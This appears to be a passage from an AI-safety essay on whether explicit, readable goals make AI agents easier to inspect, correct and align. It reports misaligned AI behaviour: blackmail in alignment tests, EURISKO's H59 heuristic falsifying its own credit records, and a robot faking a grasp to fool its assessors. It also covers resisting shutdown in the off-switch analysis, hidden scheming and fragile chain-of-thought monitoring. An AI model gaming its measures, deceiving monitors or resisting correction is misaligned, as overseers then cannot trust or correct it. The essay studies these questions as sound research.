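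Training on situations close to the test can also make a model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had learned from broader material. Learned values can also depend on irrelevant details. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a fictional scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude.

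Claude Opus 4.5 made no harmful choices in these tests. Kutasov and colleagues, most of whom work on Anthropic's models, warn that this does not guarantee safety in every situation, and that their auditing can't yet rule out catastrophic autonomous actions. They also don't fully understand why some of the methods work. A programmer who adds a context condition to a BDI plan knows exactly what has changed, whereas these researchers had to run further tests to infer what their methods had changed.

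### Adding a symbolic layer

Some researchers want to combine a language model with explicit goals managed by ordinary code. Agiollo and Omicini point out that many language-model agents describe the world in text, which can be treated as a belief base. They also warn that developers increasingly regard concepts such as belief and intention as unnecessary, and argue that this weakens the engineering of intelligent systems. This is a judgement about design, and they don't compare how predictably agents behave with and without explicit beliefs and intentions.

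In *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems*, Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff (2026) propose such a combination for factories, where separate agents may schedule production, manage energy and direct vehicles. A language model translates each agent's stated goal into a record of the goal, a general approach, the requirements, and the context in which the intention is valid. The program keeps the records of current and past intentions. Ordinary code compares each new record with those of active intentions and issues a warning if two intentions place incompatible demands on the same resource at the same time.

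In the demonstration, a production agent had the goal of running a batch from 14:00 to 16:00, which would use about 92% of peak electrical load. An energy agent had the goal of keeping the load below 80% from 13:00 to 17:00. The program calculated that the batch would exceed the limit by 12 percentage points and suggested delaying it until 17:00 or reducing its demand. In a simulation, the original schedule broke the limit and the delayed one did not.

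This design gives the language model much less influence than it has in the trading and coding agents. The model only translates the goals, and the code that checks for conflicts always gives the same answer for the same records. But that answer can be wrong if the model mistranslates a goal. For example, if it recorded the energy limit as 95%, the code would find no conflict. Markaj and colleagues plan to have an operator confirm each record. The code also compares only what the records contain, so it could miss conflicts that arise from how agents carry out compatible goals, as in Sussman's block puzzle.

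The demonstration covered one conflict between two agents in a simple simulation. Markaj and colleagues did not measure how often the system mistranslates goals, misses conflicts or raises false alarms, and they have not connected it to real factory equipment. Even the proposed version would only advise, and an agent or a person could reject its suggestions.

They also propose, but have not built, a function that would infer an agent's intention from its actions and compare it with the stated intention. Arike and colleagues could make this comparison for their trading agents because they had sorted every stock in advance by the goal it served. In a factory, the same action may serve several goals, so the function would first have to work out which one the agent was pursuing.

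## The argument that explicit goals make alignment easier

Markaj and colleagues' factory design keeps goals in records so that ordinary code can compare them. A much broader argument holds that storing goals in readable form would make advanced AI easier to align than training goals into it. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. People can read the system's goals.
2. The goals they read are the ones that direct what the system does.
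3. Those goals, as written, are what people want.
4. All this remains true as the system becomes more capable or changes its own code.

The conclusion needs all four premises. The agent that cycled onto a frozen road had a readable goal that directed its behaviour, and it crashed because nobody had written a condition about ice. But the argument compares agents with explicit goals to learned agents, so a premise that holds imperfectly can still support the conclusion if learned agents do worse on the same point.

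### Four proposals

In *Agent programming in the cognitive era* (2020), Bordini, El Fallah Seghrouchni and colleagues respond to a prediction that developers would soon train intelligent systems instead of programming them. They argue that BDI languages offer "greater intelligibility and verifiability compared to agents where programs are learned". Agiollo and Omicini (2025) continue this line of thought in their defence of explicit beliefs and intentions.

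Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, aimed more ambitiously to design a goal system for machines that might become far more intelligent than people. Its only top-level goal is "Friendliness", roughly benefiting humans and not harming them. Every other goal has value only while the system expects it to serve that one. Yudkowsky imagines a planet with a bitter political dispute over which side of the road to drive on. A Friendly traffic controller there would aim to minimise accidents, so it would direct cars to whichever side caused fewer. When a critic objected on a mailing list that dividing goals into higher and lower ones did not solve the problem, *Re: AI:This is how we do it* replied that the division was only "meant to clarify the question" and that the solution required much more theory.

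In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) applied the argument to agents in which a program stores beliefs, desires and plans as sentences and repeatedly calls a language model to process them. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election, which anyone can read in his file, and spends the day asking people for their votes.

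*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, places the explicit specification outside the agent. People write a mathematical specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a model of how the world works. A verifier then looks for a proof that the AI system will meet the specification in that model. The system itself may be a neural network with no written goal. The aim is "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees".

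| Proposal | What people write down | What the system may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Bordini and colleagues | Goals, plans and context conditions | Perception and some behaviours |
| Yudkowsky | A top-level goal and the way other goals depend on it | Much of what Friendliness requires in practice |
| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | Goals and constraints, as sentences | The reasoning that turns goals into plans and actions |
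| Dalrymple and colleagues | A safety specification and a model of the world | Potentially everything inside the agent |

### Reading the goals

Explicit architectures have readable goals almost by definition, but reading one entry is much easier than understanding a whole program. TacAir-Soar's pilots had over 450 subtasks, and the Daimler engineers struggled with dependencies that their goal diagram did not show. As agents improve, the program text may also become less informative about how they will act. Bordini and colleagues expect developers to stop programming exactly what an agent will do and instead supply strategy, advice and social norms for it to take into account, leaving it to settle the details.

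Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a less capable AI system could check many of an agent's stored sentences for plans to seek power. They also argue that people don't need to understand everything inside an agent, since we can explain what people do by their beliefs and desires without reading their neurons. Systems that don't act on beliefs and desires can baffle even experts. When the Go program AlphaGo played its 37th move in an important match, live commentators thought it was a mistake, but it proved pivotal to the program's victory.

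Learned agents have since become easier to read, because many language models write out their reasoning before they act. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues argued that developers should monitor this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They called the opportunity fragile, since further training could make the reasoning less legible and future models might not reason in words at all. Training can't make a BDI agent's goals illegible. Explicit goals are therefore still easier to read, but the advantage is smaller than it was in 2020.

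### The entry called "GOAL"

A readable goal entry is useful only if it directs the agent. McDermott's *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) is the classic warning on this point. McDermott complained that researchers gave programs and data structures names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then credited the software with whatever the name implied. Such a researcher "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself", in a passage that Mitchell (2021) quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. The longer extract in *wishful mnemonics* (2023) includes McDermott's remedy, which is to call the program's main loop "G0034" instead of "UNDERSTAND" and see whether anyone still believes that it understands.

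The go-home agent partly passes this test. If a programmer renames its goal G0034, the program runs as before. A reader can still work out that G0034 triggers three plans, that each plan ends at the agent's house, and that the interpreter tries another plan when one fails. G0034 therefore works as a commitment to travel home. But the old name also suggested that the agent wanted to *be* at home, and nothing in a purely procedural goal expresses that.

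Mitchell finds the same habit in recent descriptions of learned systems. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, said that AlphaGo's goal was to beat the best human players, which attributes its makers' ambition to the program. Language agents may seem less open to McDermott's criticism, since their files contain sentences that describe goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini maintain that the "functional roles of these beliefs and desires are enforced by the architecture". Architectures may nevertheless differ in how they treat text. A programmer could build an agent that does the opposite of each stored task, and a reader who knew this could still interpret the file.

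In a language agent, however, the model's training determines what it does with the stored text. Changing an entry can show whether it directs behaviour. Deleting "go-home" from a BDI agent's events stops the journey home, because nothing else triggers the plans for it. When researchers replaced the profit goal in a trading agent's prompt, the architecture passed the new goal to the model, Qwen3-235B, but did not enforce it, and the model consistently kept pursuing profit.

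Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered the possibility that an advanced model inside an agent might have goals of its own and secretly serve them while planning, say, a Valentine's Day party. They gave several reasons for thinking this unlikely:

- Nobody tells the model that its answers are steering an agent.
- The model doesn't know how the agent's architecture works.
- Its weights do not change while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long-term scheme only by storing information in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

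The first two reasons applied to the agents of 2023, which often used a model to answer one narrow question at a time. Many newer agents give the model a list of tools and tell it to carry out a task, and developers train models to work independently for long periods. The point about memory is stronger, because a model would need records to carry out a complicated scheme. But a model with a stable preference could reach the same decision each time the program called it, without storing a plan.

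In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models sometimes justified an answer without mentioning the hint in the prompt that had led them to it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that language agents would not receive biased prompts, and said they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. But an agent that reads email or web pages receives text from people who may want to influence it, and the trading agents drifted under this kind of pressure.

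### Writing down what people want

An explicit goal that fully controls a powerful system could be dangerous if the goal is wrong. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the example of a machine told to make people smile. It could paralyse their facial muscles into a permanent grin. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with those muscles directly, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it could implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. Each of these instructions is easy to read, and the machine follows each one literally.

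The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that when an objective leaves out something people care about, a machine that optimises it will often push the omitted thing to an extreme. An order to reach the airport as fast as possible, for instance, omits the speed limit and the passenger's safety. A programmer can add both, but the machine may then exploit something else that the order left out.

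A program called EURISKO did this to the designers of a war game. Its creator, Lenat (1983), describes in *EURISKO* how it prepared for a tournament of Traveller, in which each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules for designing ships and fighting battles ran to more than a hundred pages. Lenat added 146 concepts from the game to the program. It then designed fleets, simulated battles between them and drew general lessons from the results.

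Most players in the 1981 tournament brought about 20 large ships with enormous guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Some of its designs exploited differences between the written rules and a real battle. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave each a crew of 101, so the first hit killed one person and left the ship fully staffed.

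After EURISKO won, the organisers changed the rules to remove the features it had exploited, but it won again in 1982 with a fleet made up mostly of fast ships with no armour. Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that they then told Lenat they would discontinue the tournaments if EURISKO entered and won a third time. Lenat was happy because he wanted to win, but the game's designers had written their rules as carefully as they could and still failed to express what they meant. Lenat suggests that the program found the loopholes partly because it had no common sense about what a fleet should look like. He also reviewed its work about every 12 hours of running time, discarding bad ideas, and gave himself 60% of the credit for the win.

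Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language models can supply the missing common sense. They cite an experiment in which researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for raising the bottom of the red brick. The robot learned to flip the brick over. Researchers can tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, and its model would not count flipping the brick as success. An agent that has to open chests can also treat keys as only a means, and stop collecting them once it has enough.

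This is a strong reply to Bostrom's examples as they stand, because current models have plainly learned that nobody means a paralysed face. But it also means that the written sentence no longer specifies the goal by itself. "Organise a Valentine's Day party" does not mention the budget, the guests' allergies or the neighbours, and the agent fills these in from what its model has learned. Someone reading the file sees only the short sentence, so relying more on learned common sense leaves less of the goal in readable form. A developer could write out everything the agent should consider, but would then face the same problem as Traveller's designers.

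Yudkowsky had also wanted a system that would act on its programmers' intent instead of "blindly following a definition that has outlived the intent of the programmers". Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal allows less of this flexibility, because a verifier needs an exact specification. It is easy to specify a voltage limit for a power grid exactly, but not a ban on harming people. Their approach therefore looks most promising for systems with narrow tasks and measurable dangers.

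### EURISKO and changes to its own rules

EURISKO is also relevant to whether explicit goals would survive self-modification, because Lenat designed it to improve its own methods. It stored each rule of thumb, or heuristic, in the same readable format as its other concepts, so that heuristics could create and revise other heuristics. Each heuristic had a Worth from 0 to 1,000, meant to reflect how useful it had been. The program used Worth when choosing which heuristics to apply.

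One of the first heuristics EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but could not at first see from reading the rule why it was so good. When they watched it run, they found that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so its high Worth came from other rules' work.

Lenat reports that this kind of cheating was particularly difficult to prevent because the rules had full access to the program's code, which would have included any safeguard he added. He finally protected a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not change. Another odd heuristic was that all machine-created heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. Luckily, it was one of the first the program eliminated, which solved the problem.

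H59 falsified the record that the program used to judge usefulness, but left the program's stated aim of favouring useful rules unchanged. Someone who read only the aim would have found nothing wrong, just as a BDI agent's goals look the same whether its beliefs are true or false. A system that can change its own code therefore needs its measurements protected as well as its goals.

The evidence for this episode is a single paragraph by Lenat, the program's creator. Johnson, who interviewed him, describes a slightly different mechanism, in which the heuristic searched for concepts that already had a high Worth and entered its own name as their creator. The heuristic receives false credit in both accounts, and Lenat had little reason to invent an embarrassing bug. Researchers may now be able to check the details. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in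 public archives* that the code turned up in 2023, and seveno4's *EURISKO*, an online copy, includes instructions for running it.

Learned agents also find ways to score well without doing what their trainers want. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a robot that human assessors were training to grasp a ball. It learned to hover its arm between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. Cheating is therefore not unique to explicit systems, and Lenat could at least study the text of H59. His explicit control code also let EURISKO explain what it was doing and notice when it might be in an endless loop. But Lenat had made that code explicit so that the program could modify it, and the modifications always caused bugs.

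Lenat's protected code worked for a program that could not attack it. Yudkowsky ruled out relying on such limits because he thought measures that depend on a machine's "limited intelligence" would eventually fail. His 2001 design was meant to give the machine reasons to repair its own mistakes. According to Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI*, it included one method for recovering from errors in the top-level goal and another for errors in the goal architecture itself. But a system that repairs its goals needs a standard for recognising errors, and that standard can also be wrong. If the standard relies on a record, as EURISKO's measure of worth did, a faulty process may corrupt that record too.

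### Were explicit systems too weak to matter?

Even if all four premises hold for BDI agents and programs like EURISKO, critics can object that these systems are too weak to worry about. According to LessWrong's article on EURISKO, a major weakness was that someone had to give the program many concepts and rules of thumb before it could work on a new subject. Lenat later began Cyc, a huge database of common-sense knowledge, to overcome this. EURISKO also found no powerful new heuristics specific to the elementary mathematics it worked on. The objection is serious for the whole argument because if making a system explicit also keeps it weak, developers who want more capable systems will use something else.

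Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini foresaw this competition. They thought language agents might be worse than agents trained with rewards at tasks that require practical skill or experiment, and that investment would then move to the trained agents. As a compromise, they suggested keeping an architecture based on readable beliefs and desires but letting trained modules handle narrow tasks. Bordini and colleagues similarly imagine systems in which programmed code supervises some learned behaviours or makes the high-level decisions.

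Such a hybrid preserves the most safety where people can define the danger exactly and the machine can measure it. Suppose a rover has a learned driver and a programmed rule that the battery must never fall below 20%. The rule can work even if nobody understands the driver, because the rover can measure its battery and stop. A rule against driving over scientifically valuable rocks is much harder to enforce, because a program must first recognise the rocks, and it would probably use another learned system to do so.

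Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini proposed another way to limit the learned part of an agent. Developers could keep the language model at roughly the level of GPT-4 and improve the agent's memory, speed and tools instead. GPT-4 could also grade a stronger model's plans for danger, and the program would block any plan that failed. Developers did build language agents in large numbers, as the two expected, but they used models beyond that level and trained them with rewards. The resulting agents have readable goals outside the model, but much of their decision-making comes from the kind of training whose risks the explicit design was supposed to avoid. A separate model can still check an agent's plans, but the value of this check depends on whether the written plan reveals what the agent will do.

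### Easier to inspect, correct or align

Advocates of explicit goals sometimes move from one claimed benefit to another, among easier inspection, correction and alignment, without separate evidence for each. Inspecting a system means finding out what goals and plans it has. Correcting it means changing those goals and getting the intended change in behaviour. Aligning it means making it act as people intend, including in situations they did not foresee.

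BDI programs are clearly easier to inspect than neural networks. They are also easier to correct in one sense, because a programmer can change a context condition and know exactly which test will now apply. The change's effects on the whole program may be harder to predict, which is why the Remote Agent team often left known bugs alone as the flight approached. A more capable system might also resist correction if it reasoned that a new goal, or a shutdown, would prevent it from achieving its present goal.

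Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues analysed this problem in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and let a person decide whether to allow it. Let U be the action's value to the person. If the person always decides correctly, the machine can expect the following values:

- acting at once: E[U]
- switching off: 0
- letting the person decide: E[max(U, 0)]

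E stands for the average over the machine's uncertainty. Suppose that, by the machine's estimate, the action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. Letting the person decide has an expected value of 8, because the person will stop the action when it would do harm. The machine therefore has a reason to accept correction.

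Now suppose its programmers have written the goal as a fixed formula that gives the action a value of 10. The machine gains nothing by asking, and if the person wrongly refuses one time in ten, asking lowers the expected value to 9. A goal that is explicit and certain can make a capable machine harder to correct. Russell recommends building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. This could make the machines more likely to accept correction, but no one could read the complete goal in a file. The go-home agent has a fixed goal and doesn't resist being switched off, but only because it cannot reason about the switch.

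Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer illustrative numbers for alignment itself. They start from an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who assigns a probability to each of six propositions. They use only the last four, which concern what happens if developers build artificial general intelligence. Multiplying these four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier propositions being true, gives about a 10% chance that people will catastrophically lose control of AI. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents make the first three of the four propositions less likely, and they work through a large and a modest reduction.

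| Condition | Carlsmith | Modest reduction | Large reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than similar unsafe ones | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.325 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | About 10% | About 1.9% | About 0.05% |

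The reductions all depend on the premise that the readable goals direct the agent. If that premise is false, language agents are no easier to align, and their power-seeking may be no easier to detect. Suppose the premise has an even chance of being false, and the risk stays at 10% if it is. The overall risk is then about 5%, even with the large reduction if the premise is true. That is a hundred times the figure in the last column. The estimate therefore depends much more on confidence in the premise than on the size of the reductions.

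Making agents reliably follow written goals could also create a different danger, because they would follow a criminal's goals too. For this reason, Yum argued in 2024 that making AI easier to align is likely to make people less safe overall. Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns but replies that the argument about language agents was always about losing control of AI, not deliberate misuse. Readable goals could help investigators recognise misuse if they had access to the agent's files, but someone running the agent on a private computer could withhold those files.
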